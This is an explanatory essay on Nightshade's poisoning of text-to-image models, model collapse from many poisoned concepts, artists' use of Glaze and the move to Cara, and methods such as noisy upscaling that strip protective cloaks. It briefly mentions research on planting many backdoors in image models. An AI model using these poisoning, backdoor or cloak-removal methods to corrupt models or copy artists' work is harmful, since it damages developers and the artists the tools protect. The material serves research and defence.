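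The SDXL tests probably don't answer this objection, even though SDXL's developers had trained it on more than 170 million pairs before the Chicago group added any poison. An update changes what the model has already learned, so even a small set of new pictures can have a large effect. For this reason, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, gives the new data a separate weight in its analysis. The poison's effect in the SDXL tests probably depended on its share of the update. If a company updated its model with 100 million pairs, the same 100 samples would make up a share a thousand times smaller than in the tests.

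Another experiment in the Nightshade paper is a better guide to how many poison samples larger datasets would require. The team repeatedly trained its small model from scratch, each time with more clean images related to the targeted concept. The number of poison samples needed for a 90% success rate rose linearly with the number of those clean images, and averaged 2% of it.

At that 2% rate, 100 samples are enough when the dataset has 5,000 related clean pictures. For "dragon", with its 1,040 related pairs per million, the attacker needs about 21 samples for every million pairs in the dataset. That is still a tiny share of the whole, and in that sense the paper overturned the old belief, but the number of samples needed grows with the dataset. The 2% figure also comes from one small model, and the team did not test it by training a model on hundreds of millions of pairs.

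Ben Zhao, who led the Nightshade project, said that it would be difficult to do real damage to larger models trained on billions of samples when the question of malicious use came up, according to TheBlaze.

### From "dog" to "husky"

Poisoning one word also affects related words, which the team calls bleed-through. A text encoder turns words with similar meanings into similar numbers, so training that changes what "dog" produces also changes what "puppy" and "husky" produce. Without this effect, a developer could get round the poison by quietly replacing "dog" in people's prompts with "big puppy".

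The team measured this on SDXL by grouping concepts by their distance from the poisoned concept in the text encoder's embedding space. The table shows how often the model generated wrong images for the concepts in each group. Only the concept in the first row was poisoned.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group (average) | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
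| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 300 samples, the poison ruined most pictures of about seventy other concepts but barely affected nearly two thousand others. This spread gives each sample a wider effect, but it also means artists can't confine the damage to the subject they chose.

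Poisoning one concept can also damage others that are not close to it in the text encoder but often appear with it in captions. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", SDXL also failed on "a dragon", "a castle in the Lord of the Rings" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", an illustrator known for fantasy book covers. A plain castle, a chair and a painting by Van Gogh came out normally. The evidence for this kind of spread is mainly example pictures, so it is weaker than the figures in the table.

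*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), which appeared in the same month as Nightshade, found the same effect by a different method. In its experiments, Stable Diffusion was trained to produce hateful memes in response to certain harmless prompts, and it began to produce them for prompts that nobody had targeted too. The paper attributes this to similarity between concepts, which isn't always obvious to people because the model may relate things that they would consider unrelated.

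The effects of separate attacks can also combine. The Chicago group poisoned one model so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionism, using 100 poison samples for each. A prompt for a dog in a fantasy art style then produced a cat in something like an impressionist style.

### When many words fail at once

The team then poisoned a growing number of concepts in SDXL, using 100 samples for each, and measured the effect on the whole model with two scores. The alignment score measures how well generated images match their prompts (higher is better), and FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

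| Model | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, clean | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL, 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL, 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL, 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, a model from 2017 | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Poisoning 250 concepts made SDXL perform worse than a model from 2017, and poisoning 500 brought its output close to noise, even for prompts as general as "a person" or "a painting".

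This result requires much more poison than the attack on a single word. At 100 samples each, 250 concepts take 25,000 samples, which is between a fifth and a third of the data in the update, depending on whether it had 100,000 or 50,000 clean pairs. That is at least the 20% that older attacks needed. The small model that the team trained from scratch withstood the attack until about 500 concepts were poisoned. If each of those also had 100 samples, the poison made up roughly 5% of the data.

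Ding and colleagues studied this collapse, which they called implosion, more closely. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of 50,000 pairs, with 40 poison samples per concept, and prompted the models for common objects whose names they had not poisoned. The clean model generated 90% of these correctly. The figure fell to 72% when Nightshade-style samples poisoned 100 concepts and made up 8% of the data, and to 62% with 250 concepts. Plain mislabelling lowered it further, to 44% with 250 concepts. Nightshade's disguised samples are harder to find but less potent, because each picture keeps some of what it really shows.

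Ding and colleagues' explanation starts from the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which link words to pictures. If only a few words are paired with the wrong pictures, the model can learn those as exceptions without affecting other words. As the number grows, the exceptions start to conflict. "Dog" is now linked to features of both dogs and cats, "cat" to features of both cats and chairs, and words close to either one pick up some of each mix. The model can't fit all these pairings at once, so it learns something like an average of many unrelated pictures, which resembles none of them. They saw this in maps of which parts of a picture respond to a given word. For "seashell", which they had not poisoned, the outline of a shell broke up into scattered noise as they poisoned more concepts.

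To put a number on the conflict, they defined the alignment difficulty of a training set:

AD = 0.8 × F + 0.2 × S

F is the average mismatch between a picture and its caption. S measures how far the similarities among the pictures differ from the similarities among their captions. The clean data scored 0.441, and the data with 500 mislabelled concepts scored 0.592.

Ding and colleagues proved that the difficulty can rise with the number of poisoned concepts, under the simplifying assumption that clean pictures of different things are completely distinct. They conjectured that a model collapses once the difficulty exceeds its capacity to learn, but their analysis can't determine where that point lies. The score also doesn't work equally well for both kinds of poison. Data with 500 disguised concepts scored slightly lower than data with 100 mislabelled ones, yet did more damage, probably because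 the team calculated the score with CLIP, whose features Nightshade's perturbations hardly change.

The collapse itself appears to be a real effect, because it occurred in several models and in both fine-tuning and training from scratch. By 2026, researchers were treating it as an obstacle to other attacks. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) also attributes the collapse to conflicting training signals, and looks for a way to avoid them so that an attacker can plant many backdoors in a model that otherwise works normally. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger.

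### A price on scraping

The team says on the project's website that Nightshade is meant to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data, so that developers find it more attractive to pay for pictures, and "not to break models" (quoted in MediaNama, 2024). Zhao said on a University of Chicago podcast that the tool was meant to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright". According to The Week's *Nightshade*, he compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

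If Nightshade is a deterrent, this is compatible with a paper that shows how to reduce SDXL to noise, despite the apparent conflict. Developers who take only licensed pictures get clean files from the owners and face no risk, while those who scrape everything risk a failed training run. Deterrence requires a real threat, and the collapse of the model is the most serious one.

Poisoning is also more likely to set a company back than to destroy its model. Ding and colleagues found that the practical remedy for a collapsed model is to go back to a version from before the poisoning. A company that keeps its old versions still has a working model, but it loses the time and computing power it spent on the update, which can be a great deal of money.

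However, the team can't control how far the damage goes, because it distributes the program for free and each artist chooses a tag to suit the picture. If enough people poison enough different subjects, together they carry out the attack on many concepts, even if nobody intends to break a model. Shan's dissertation even suggests some coordination. Disney, for example, could poison its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other owners on how to handle pictures of mermaids.

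Shan also argues that Nightshade would be useful even if developers learned to detect it. The paper's tests of several defences found none that helped much, but a developer with a better detector would presumably discard the poisoned pictures, which is what artists who don't want their work in the training data asked for. The argument fails if the developer can remove the perturbation and use the pictures anyway, and the dissertation concedes that the tools are "not foolproof" and that a sophisticated opponent can find ways round them.

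The user guide currently recommends that artists not label their pictures as poisoned, because developers could then easily filter them out. Being filtered out might suit an artist who only wants to stay out of the training data. The advice makes sense for deterrence, however, because a developer who knows that some pictures are poisoned, but not which ones, has to consider the risk in everything it scrapes.

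## Artists take up the tools and move to Cara, 2024

The more artists use the tools, the more seriously developers have to take that risk. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. In 2024 Claire Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, reported 3.75 million downloads of Glaze, which had come out ten months before Nightshade. Zhao counted five million by December 2024, 21 months after Glaze's release, and University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* later reported almost seven million. The latest combined figure for Glaze and Nightshade is almost nine million, reported by the University of Cambridge in June 2025.

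### What a download count leaves out

These download figures can't show how many pictures artists have protected. An artist who installs each new version may be counted several times, and some people try the program once and give up. Researchers download it to test it, and so do people who want to defeat it. The figures also leave out artists who use the web version. The Chicago team can't see how much art its users cloak, because the desktop program contacts the team's servers only to check for updates, according to the Glaze website.

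If each of the nine million downloads had led to ten cloaked or poisoned pictures online, which is a generous guess, the total of 90 million would equal about 1.5% of the pairs in LAION-5B. But the overall share matters little for either tool, since Glaze works artist by artist and Nightshade subject by subject. A million poisoned portraits, for example, would have little effect on the pictures a model makes of a lighthouse.

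### Hardware, time and visible marks

The team later admitted that when it released Glaze, "we did not understand how artists typically worked". Many artists drew on phones or tablets, and few had a computer with a powerful graphics card. On an ordinary processor, the first version took about seven minutes per picture, so a portfolio of 200 pieces would have taken a full day. Glaze 2, released in 2024, was faster, according to VentureBeat's *Glaze 2*.

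In August 2023 the team opened WebGlaze, a free site where artists can upload a picture from any device with a browser and get the cloaked version back. The processing runs on Amazon servers that the team rents with research grants. The team recommends the site to anyone with a Mac, an older PC or one of several cheaper graphics cards. According to the Glaze Project, WebGlaze gives the same protection as the desktop program, except that users can't choose how long the software spends on each picture. They also have to send their unprotected work to someone else's server, which isn't necessary with the desktop program.

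WebGlaze is invitation-only. Any artist who doesn't use generative AI can get an invitation by messaging the team on Twitter or Instagram. Email also works but is slower, a drawback for people who have left those platforms over AI. Team members also hand out invitations at conventions, and Zhao planned to take about 500 to the Lightbox Expo in October 2025.

Cloaks also leave marks on the picture, which better hardware doesn't fix. The team says version 2.0 reduced them, but when Hönig and colleagues compared it with version 1.1.1 on drawings by nulevoy, a cartoon-style artist, the newer version left more visible marks, spread evenly across the picture. They tested only one artist, at the strongest setting, so both accounts may be right for different pictures. Still, a cartoonist who wants the most protection probably has to accept more damage. The team publishes advice on choosing a lower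 intensity.

Glaze also requires upkeep. After researchers published an attack on it in 2024, the Glaze Project wrote that artists "will update their tools and re-glaze their images as needed". For someone with a large portfolio, this means processing every image again and replacing every upload on every site.

### How many artists use them

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the best survey of actual use. It received 203 usable responses from artists who share work online, most of whom earned money from it. Of these, 169 had done something in response to AI art, and 71% of that group used Glaze, or about 59% of everyone surveyed. Some also mentioned Nightshade or watermarks. About as many artists held work back as used Glaze. 60% had cut down on what they shared online, according to UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers*, and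 about half shared only low-resolution images.

The 59% figure is almost certainly too high for artists in general. Liu and colleagues recruited through artists' social circles, Discord channels and professional networks, where Glaze was already well known, and two of Liu's co-authors, Shan and Zhao, had built Glaze.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 personal websites of members of two American artists' associations. About a fifth of the sites ran on Squarespace, which has a single button for asking AI crawlers to stay away. Only 49 of the 293 artists using Squarespace, or 17%, had switched it on. Yet 75% of survey respondents who had just learned what robots.txt does said they expected to use it. Since so few artists used a free button, it seems unlikely that most spend minutes cloaking each picture. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Glaze, though, because Glaze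 spread among artists by word of mouth, while many probably didn't know the button existed. Of those surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

Some creators used protective tools despite doubting them. Most respondents who were new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would obey it, but 47% of the whole sample had adopted it or were interested in doing so. *Ownership*, Queen Mary University of London's report on a survey of creative workers, found similar doubts among people using Glaze and Nightshade, writing bans on AI training into their contracts or moving their work to other platforms.

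Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States and heard a wider range of reasons. One, who makes clothes, ceramics and prints, had stopped posting and now shares work only in person. A fan fiction writer had seen others put "please don't use this for AI training" above their stories and didn't think it would stop anybody. A third, who makes visual art and music and enjoys glitches, liked poisoning tools because he hoped that poisoned datasets would lead image generators to produce "something that we wouldn't expect". Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of these views is, but they suggest that download figures mix several motives.

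### Leaving Instagram

In the spring of 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told users that it would train its AI on their public posts, including photos and captions. The training would begin on 26 June, according to *Artists leave Instagram for new app called Cara after AI training updates*. Users in the European Union could object, but most people elsewhere could not. Measures against crawlers did not help, because Meta already had the files.

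Many artists responded by opening accounts on Cara, a small site founded by the photographer Jingna Zhang. It combines a portfolio with a feed of short posts and bans AI-generated images. Zhang had already let the Glaze team show a cloaked photo of hers on its website. Product Hunt's *This viral social app doesn't allow generative AI* mentioned that she was also suing Google over the training of its image generator Imagen. Administrata's *Cara, an artist-run, anti-AI social platform* reproduced a TechCrunch article in which she said Meta had angered artists by offering an opt-out and then making it hard to use.

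Cara gained hundreds of thousands of users in little more than a week, though reports differ on how many it had at the start. PetaPixel's *Cara App, an Anti-AI and Instagram Alternative, Explodes in Popularity* (2024) reported a rise from 40,000 users to 700,000 in a week. Silicon Republic's *Instagram rival Cara faces crashes and hefty bills from user surge* (2024) cited Zhang for figures of about 100,000 at the start of June and more than 900,000 by 9 June. The first count probably began a few days earlier. Statista's *Cara* put downloads of the phone app at about 314,000 in the first days of June, far fewer than the number of new accounts, presumably because many people signed up through the website.

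Zhang had avoided publicity until then because she knew what growth would cost. She had planned to finish the app's features, try out subscriptions and raise money from friends and family first, according to Fast Company's *This app went viral. Now it's struggling with success* (2024). Instead, the site crashed repeatedly, and its hosting bill rose from $2,000 a month to $100,000 for one week.

Cara let users run Glaze on their pictures within the site, so they didn't need a graphics card or a separate program. It also attached "NoAI" tags to their posts. DeviantArt first proposed the tag, a line in a page's code that signals to crawlers that the content should not be used for AI training. Crawlers can ignore it, as they can robots.txt, and far fewer sites use it. Liu and colleagues found it on just 17 of the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2024, so developers had little reason to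 build crawlers that checked for it.

Cara's growth had levelled off by July 2024. The figures from that summer count accounts, and people often open an account on a new site, post a few pictures and return to the site where their followers are. Cara kept its reputation into 2026. Taylor and colleagues discussed it that April as an example of an anti-AI platform, and in September *ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026) still named it as an alternative to ArtStation. Neither source gave a number of active users, so it is unclear how many of the 900,000 accounts stayed active.

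Artists also had good reasons to keep their old accounts. Plunkett ran an art feature at the games site Kotaku for more than ten years and estimated that 90% to 95% of the portfolios he linked to were on ArtStation. A games artist looking for work can't easily leave the site where employers look, so ArtStation's own policy mattered more to many of these artists than anything Cara could offer.

### ArtStation changes its default

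During the protests of December 2022, ArtStation had declined to apply its tags against AI training by default, so artists who didn't add them themselves had only copyright law to rely on. Kotaku's *ArtStation Responds To AI Controversy, Makes Things Worse* (2022) quotes the company's statement that it didn't want to become a gatekeeper whose terms "stifle AI research and commercialization".

Epic Games sold ArtStation in August 2026 to KitBash, which makes 3D models for film and game artists. Within a month the new owner reversed the default, so every project, including old uploads, now carries the NoAI tag unless the artist removes it. According to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*, the site also said that it will not sell or license users' art to AI companies and has no agreements that let them scrape it.

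ArtStation is also working with Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between websites and their visitors and can block crawlers it recognises. This matters more than the tag because blocking doesn't rely on crawler operators to comply. The change may be small, however, because when Liu and colleagues checked ArtStation in 2024, the site already gave automated visitors tests similar to a captcha, although its robots.txt file didn't disallow any AI crawlers. Search engines can still index portfolios, because artists want clients to find them, and ArtStation concedes that no system can make public work impossible to scrape.

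The new owner did not adopt Cara's ban on AI images. It admitted that its "CreatedWithAI" label and filters had failed to stop generated pictures from crowding out other work, and promised better tools without giving a date. One artist asked on X why the site didn't simply ban AI images, and Creative Bloq observed that ArtStation's reply didn't answer the question. Plunkett described professional artists' reactions to the whole package as somewhere between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late".

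### Work that is already elsewhere

Moving to another site doesn't protect pictures that have already been collected. A developer who downloaded a portfolio in 2022 still has it, and the move doesn't undo a model's training on those pictures. Deleting the originals helps only against developers who haven't yet downloaded them. LAION-5B lists web addresses and captions but doesn't contain the pictures, so anyone who starts working from the list today will find nothing at an address where the artist has removed the file. Even then, copies often survive on the websites of clients, fans and former employers.

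Moving to another site makes a difference for new work, especially when the platform artists leave trains AI itself. An illustrator who stops posting on Instagram no longer gives Meta each new picture directly. Meta also runs crawlers, but on another site they have to get past any blocking there, and Meta can't cite its own terms of service as permission.

A new platform does very little against style mimicry, because a mimic can save enough pictures by hand from any portfolio that a client can open. NoAI tags and bot blocking don't stop a person with a browser. Only a cloak such as Glaze stays with the picture after it is saved, so Glaze was probably the more useful of Cara's two protections.

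Artists with years of uncloaked work online can still gain something by starting to use Glaze, since it did well in its makers' tests even when most of the mimic's pictures were uncloaked. But a mimic who knows when an artist began using Glaze can choose older pictures, and one who can remove the cloaks can use the newer ones too.

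## How cloaks are removed, and the Glaze team's replies, 2023 to 2026

A mimic who can find only cloaked pictures by an artist can try to remove the cloaks before fine-tuning a model on the pictures. Compressing the pictures or adding noise made little difference in the Glaze team's own tests. In October 2023, *IMPRESS* tried a method that was designed for image generators and relies on a trace that a cloak leaves in the picture.

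### The round trip through the decoder

Passing an ordinary painting through an image generator's encoder and decoder leaves it almost unchanged, but a cloaked painting comes out noticeably different. This happens because the cloak has altered the painting's features, and the decoder draws the image from those altered features. A mimic can measure this change without the original painting.

IMPRESS adds a second perturbation to undo the first. As Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, describe it, the software searches for the change δ that solves

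minimise ‖(x_c + δ) − D(Φ(x_c + δ))‖², with LPIPS(x_c + δ, x_c) < p

where x_c is the cloaked picture, Φ the encoder, D the decoder and p the limit on visible change. The method assumes that a picture that survives the round trip must be close to the original. This is plausible but not certain. A slightly blurred painting also survives it well, since it has less fine detail to lose.

Shan and Wu, of the Glaze team, ran the IMPRESS code on artists they chose themselves. The original tests had used Monet and Van Gogh, whom Stable Diffusion could already imitate, so a model might produce a decent Monet even if the cleaning had worked badly. With two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations were full of visible flaws. The method also did poorly on Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, historical painters whose work has smooth surfaces, and it blurred pictures that had never been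 cloaked.

The team also objected to using CLIP to check whether an imitation belongs to the right genre, because CLIP will classify even a very bad cubist painting as cubist. The team's own 2023 paper had used the same check, which the team says it stopped using that October. The objections are reasonable, but the evidence for them is a handful of example pictures that the team chose while defending its own tool.

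*IMPRESS* also tried adding the round-trip test to the search for the cloak, as an artist might, so that the cloaked picture would come back unchanged. Such a cloak was hard to make effective. This isn't surprising, because a cloak works by making the features describe a different style, and the round trip reveals that difference.

### Why noise and upscaling work together

In 2024 Hönig and colleagues found a better method they called noisy upscaling, which combines two steps that don't work well alone. The mimic adds random noise to the cloaked picture and then runs it through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in fine detail.

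Adding random noise to a cloaked picture leaves most of the cloak's effect in place, because the random shifts in colour mostly cancel out. A model trained on noisy pictures also learns to reproduce the noise.

On its own, the upscaler preserves the cloak as if it were part of the painting. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, explain that adding noise helps because the upscaler's developers trained it on pictures with added noise. It has learned to replace grain with the kind of detail that pictures usually have, so when noise covers the cloak, it replaces both.

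A simplified formula shows the trade-off. If y is the noisy picture, the upscaler looks, roughly, for the picture z that solves

maximise log p(z) − ‖y − z‖² / 2σ²

Here p(z) measures how plausible z is as an ordinary picture, and σ is the amount of noise the upscaler assumes is in y. When σ is small, any departure from y is heavily penalized, so the cloak stays. When σ is larger, small departures are penalized only lightly, and p(z) determines the fine detail. Hardly any ordinary pictures contain a cloak, so the most plausible result is one without it. The composition and broad brushwork survive because changing them would still require a large departure from y. But if σ is too large, p(z) also determines how the artist's finer brushwork looks.

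### What people could tell apart

Hönig and colleagues tested the tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on work by ten artists, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the base model. Besides noisy upscaling, they tried to remove the cloaks with noise alone, an improved version of IMPRESS, and DiffPure, which adds noise and then uses an image generator to remove it.

People then compared pairs of generated pictures, one from a model trained on an artist's protected art, usually after cleaning, and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the first picture. A rate of 50% means that people couldn't tell the two apart, so the protection had no effect, and a rate near zero means that it worked.

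The median success rate for noisy upscaling, meaning the share of pairs in which people preferred the imitation made from cleaned pictures, was above 40%. The small disadvantage could come from leftover cloak or from detail lost in cleaning, and the test can't separate the two. Either way, it is a small obstacle for a mimic, who can generate many pictures and keep the best.

This result can't be compared directly with the success rate of more than 93% that Glaze's makers had reported, because the two studies measured different things. In the 2023 survey, artists looked at a set of imitations and judged how well the protection had worked. In the 2024 study, people chose between two pictures, and a bad imitation counted in Glaze's favor only if the model would have drawn a better one without the cloak. This is a fairer test, since models sometimes draw badly for reasons unrelated to cloaks.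 However, the judges in 2024 were crowd workers rather than artists, and Shan and colleagues had already warned that such people often lack the expertise to judge mimicry.

The study's most awkward finding for the Glaze team was that the protection weakened when Hönig and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning script the team had used with a different one, although they had not cleaned the pictures. A mimic could therefore get past part of the protection without knowing that the pictures were cloaked.

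"Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI" concluded that cloaking tools give artists a "false sense of security". It also repeated an argument from research on face recognition, that artists have to act first and can't alter the copies a mimic has already saved.

### Glaze 2.1

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about the method before they published it. The team answered in a note on the Glaze website, comparing adding noise to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a model fill in the holes. Each repair removes some of the original painting along with some of the cloak, so a mimic who removes more of the cloak has less of the artist's style left to copy.

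The team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant impact on version 1 of Glaze and some on version 2.0. It then released version 2.1, with what it called short-term tweaks against the method, and promised a stronger update later. In the team's examples, noisy upscaling damaged faces, high-contrast pictures and textured art. The team had first tested its own imitation of the method. Hönig and colleagues then shared their code, which produced better pictures than the imitation had, and the team added those results to the note.

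The loss of detail matters less in some styles than in others. The team reports that the method works best on clear colours and smooth surfaces, and on styles such as anime and cartoons that base models already know well. An upscaler can easily fill in a flat area of blue. IMPRESS had trouble with smooth surfaces because it adds another perturbation, which is visible there, whereas noisy upscaling repaints them. Cartoonists therefore get the least durable protection, even though cloaks are most visible on the flat colours they use.

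The Glaze Project still describes version 2.1 as more resistant to this method. The evidence in the team's note is again a small set of example pictures, which can't be compared with the 40% figure from the user study.

### Is imperfect protection better than none?

In its note, the Glaze team describes its opponents' message as a claim that imperfect protection is worse than none. The team disagrees. It concedes that Glaze probably won't be perfect, but compares it with antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though somebody eventually gets past each version. It also thinks that Hönig and colleagues underestimate how much trouble artists will take to update their tools and cloak their pictures again.

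The comparison with antivirus software is imperfect because an antivirus update protects the whole computer from then on, including old files, while a Glaze update protects only the copies an artist uploads afterwards. It does nothing for a picture that a mimic has already saved. Spam filters are a closer match. A better filter doesn't recover money already sent to a fraudster, but it helps with the next email, as a Glaze update can help with an artist's new work.

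Whether Glaze does more good than harm depends mainly on what the artist would do without it. Suppose a cloak stops a share q of would-be mimics, being copied does the artist harm L, and using Glaze does harm c through lost time and visible marks. An artist who would post the work anyway gains qL − c, so even a weak cloak can be worthwhile for them if it is quick to apply and leaves few visible marks.

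The calculation is different for an artist who would otherwise keep the work offline. If posting brings in B in commissions, it pays only when B is greater than (1 − q)L + c. An artist who believes q is 0.9 when it is 0.2 may post work they would have been better off withholding. Hönig and colleagues have this harm in mind, and it could affect the many artists who had already cut back on posting online.

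Neither side measured q. It is probably high for casual mimics, who download pictures, run a standard script and give up when the results look wrong. It is much lower for anyone willing to add a step or two. Noisy upscaling needs no new research, because it uses an upscaler that Stability AI released in 2022, before Glaze existed. One capable mimic can also release a finished model for everyone else to use, as the student who copied Hollie Mengert's style did. For well-known artists with many would-be imitators, q therefore depends on the most capable imitator.

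The Glaze team's best argument is that law and regulation can take years and may come too late for human artists, so a year's delay has value even if someone later breaks the tool. That is a good reason to offer Glaze to artists who have to show their work to find clients, but not for anyone to start posting pictures if having them copied would seriously harm them. It is probably most sensible to keep the tool and describe it as temporary, as the team's website already does.

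### Ordinary image models as cleaners

By 2026 a mimic no longer needed a special method to remove a cloak. Pleimling and colleagues asked general-purpose models that edit pictures from written instructions to remove the noise. They tested this in eight cases covering six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against fake pictures of faces. Larger and newer models generally did better.

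Their tests on art used Mist rather than Glaze. In one, they cleaned 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings with FLUX, an openly available model, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style among the three most likely for 74.6% of the imitations, compared with 1.3% without cleaning. INSIGHT, a specialised method from 2024 that uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide, reached 48.2%. However, CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the FLUX imitations, and he is again an artist whose style the base model had already learned.

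The other test compared general models with noisy upscaling and with LightShed, a remover trained on pairs of protected and unprotected pictures. In at least 87% of pairs, participants rated images from a model trained on pictures cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o better than images from a model trained on pictures cleaned by either rival. More than 80% of the time, they even thought these images fit the subject better than images from a model trained on unprotected pictures.

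This doesn't show that GPT-4o recovers an artist's style, because the pictures were of cats. GPT-4o partly redraws what it receives, which leaves a cat recognisable but may remove the brushwork a mimic wants from a painting. The study was also small, with 15 participants in one part and six in the other. In the first part, participants found no significant difference in quality between images from clean pictures and images from pictures that still carried Mist. Either Mist had little effect on quality here or there were too few judgements to detect its effect.

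Pleimling and colleagues tested whether a tool could prepare for this kind of cleaning by putting their cleaner inside the search for the perturbation, so that each step had to allow for it. With UnGANable, which protects photos of faces, cleaning still succeeded on 83% of 17 pictures whose protection it had completely defeated before. With SIREN, which marks pictures so that their owners can trace them, the change made no difference. In both cases the search stopped making progress early. Neither tool protects style, but a cloak would probably face the same difficulty, because the cleaner removes the perturbation nearly as fast as the search can build it.

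A mimic can also choose a cleaner that doesn't share the weakness a cloak exploits. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) examines this mismatch for protections against AI editing. The owner has to calculate the perturbation against a particular model, but a copier can clean the picture with a different one. After one successful cleaning, the copier can edit the picture as often as they like.

### Perturbations that look natural

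*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why cleaning works. Perturbations that people can't see may still be easy for software to detect, because they add an unusual amount of very fine detail. In photographs, coarse variation, such as the gradual darkening of a sky, is usually much stronger than fine grain. Most protections disturb this pattern, and cleaning methods restore it.

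BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation (the picture itself stays sharp). It divides the picture into regions, such as a dog and the grass behind it, and chooses how much to blur the perturbation in each. To do so it minimises

max over b of |log(S_b(x̂) / S_b(x))|

where x is the original, x̂ the protected picture, and S_b the strength of the variation at level of detail b. The logarithm is zero when the two pictures match at that level, so the software concentrates on the worst mismatch. Rough textures can hide more fine perturbation than smooth areas can.

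Kim and colleagues then gave the opponent a large advantage by trying seven cleaning methods on each picture, including noisy upscaling, and counting only the one that worked best. The table shows how much AI edits of 80 protected photos differed from edits of the originals, so a higher number means better protection.

| Protection | Before cleaning | After the best cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
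| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% |
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% |

After cleaning, BlurGuard's lead over AdvDM was about 10%. It looks about twice as good as its rivals in the last column because its effect was much weaker before cleaning. Applying the same blurring to Mist worked better, raising Mist's score after cleaning from 91.0 to 137.9, with slightly less visible change.

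These figures are for editing photos with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and the seven methods didn't include the large general models that Pleimling and colleagues used. Still, they independently recommend putting perturbations into a picture's coarser detail. Coarse changes are harder to remove without changing the picture itself, but also harder to hide from people.

### Some pictures are harder to protect than others

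All of these studies report averages, so an illustrator can learn little from them about the picture they are about to post. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 300 artworks individually. They protected each with six methods at nine strengths, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the result, and scored the imitations. A score of 0 means the protection made no difference, and 1 means the model imitated the artwork no better than it could have without seeing it. The methods included AdvDM, PhotoGuard and StyleProtect, but not Glaze.

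The same method at the same strength protected some artworks well and others hardly at all. Scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs with different random starts. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others, so the difficulty depends largely on the artwork.

An artist could test how well a picture is protected by fine-tuning a model on the protected version, but this needs a graphics card and more computing than applying the protection. Kang and colleagues trained a small program to predict the level of protection from properties of the picture, such as its texture and colours, and from how existing models respond to the protected version. This takes about an eighth as much computing as fine-tuning. On one measure of style, 12.8% of the artworks predicted to reach a set level of protection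 failed to do so, compared with 19.2% for predictions based on a method's average and 9.5% for predictions based on fine-tuning a model once.

Their tool, PATINA, uses these predictions to pick the weakest protection that should be enough for each picture. At the same average visibility, 96% of artworks reached the chosen level, compared with 82% when every artwork got the same treatment. The improvement was largest for the quarter of artworks that were hardest to protect, where the share that fell short dropped from 48% to 3%. But the level was modest. Five raters set it at the point where about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use, so a mimic could still use the other half.

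Noisy upscaling undid much of this. Even at the greatest strength, the best single method kept only about half of the artworks above the chosen level. But PATINA could predict fairly well which ones would fail. It flagged 48% of the artworks. A third of those stayed above the level after cleaning, compared with 74% of the others. An artist could use such a warning to decide whether to publish a picture at low resolution or show it only to clients. This partly answers the objection that cloaks give false security, because the artist no longer has to assume that every cloak works equally well. However, the warning covers only the cleaning methods the program was trained on, and a mimic may use a later one.

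### Copying from one reference picture

In every case so far, the mimic fine-tunes a model. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o, and users filled social media with photos redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. They only had to upload a photo and name the style. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) compared GPT-4o's images with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Midjourney v6.1, and found GPT-4o's Ghibli style remarkably faithful, with vivid colours and soft contours.

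Cloaks could not have prevented this, because the uploaded photo supplied only the content and the model had already learned the style. If a model can't reproduce an artist's style from the artist's name, a mimic can upload one of the artist's pictures and ask for something else in the same style. The model uses the picture only while generating the new image and retains nothing from it afterwards.

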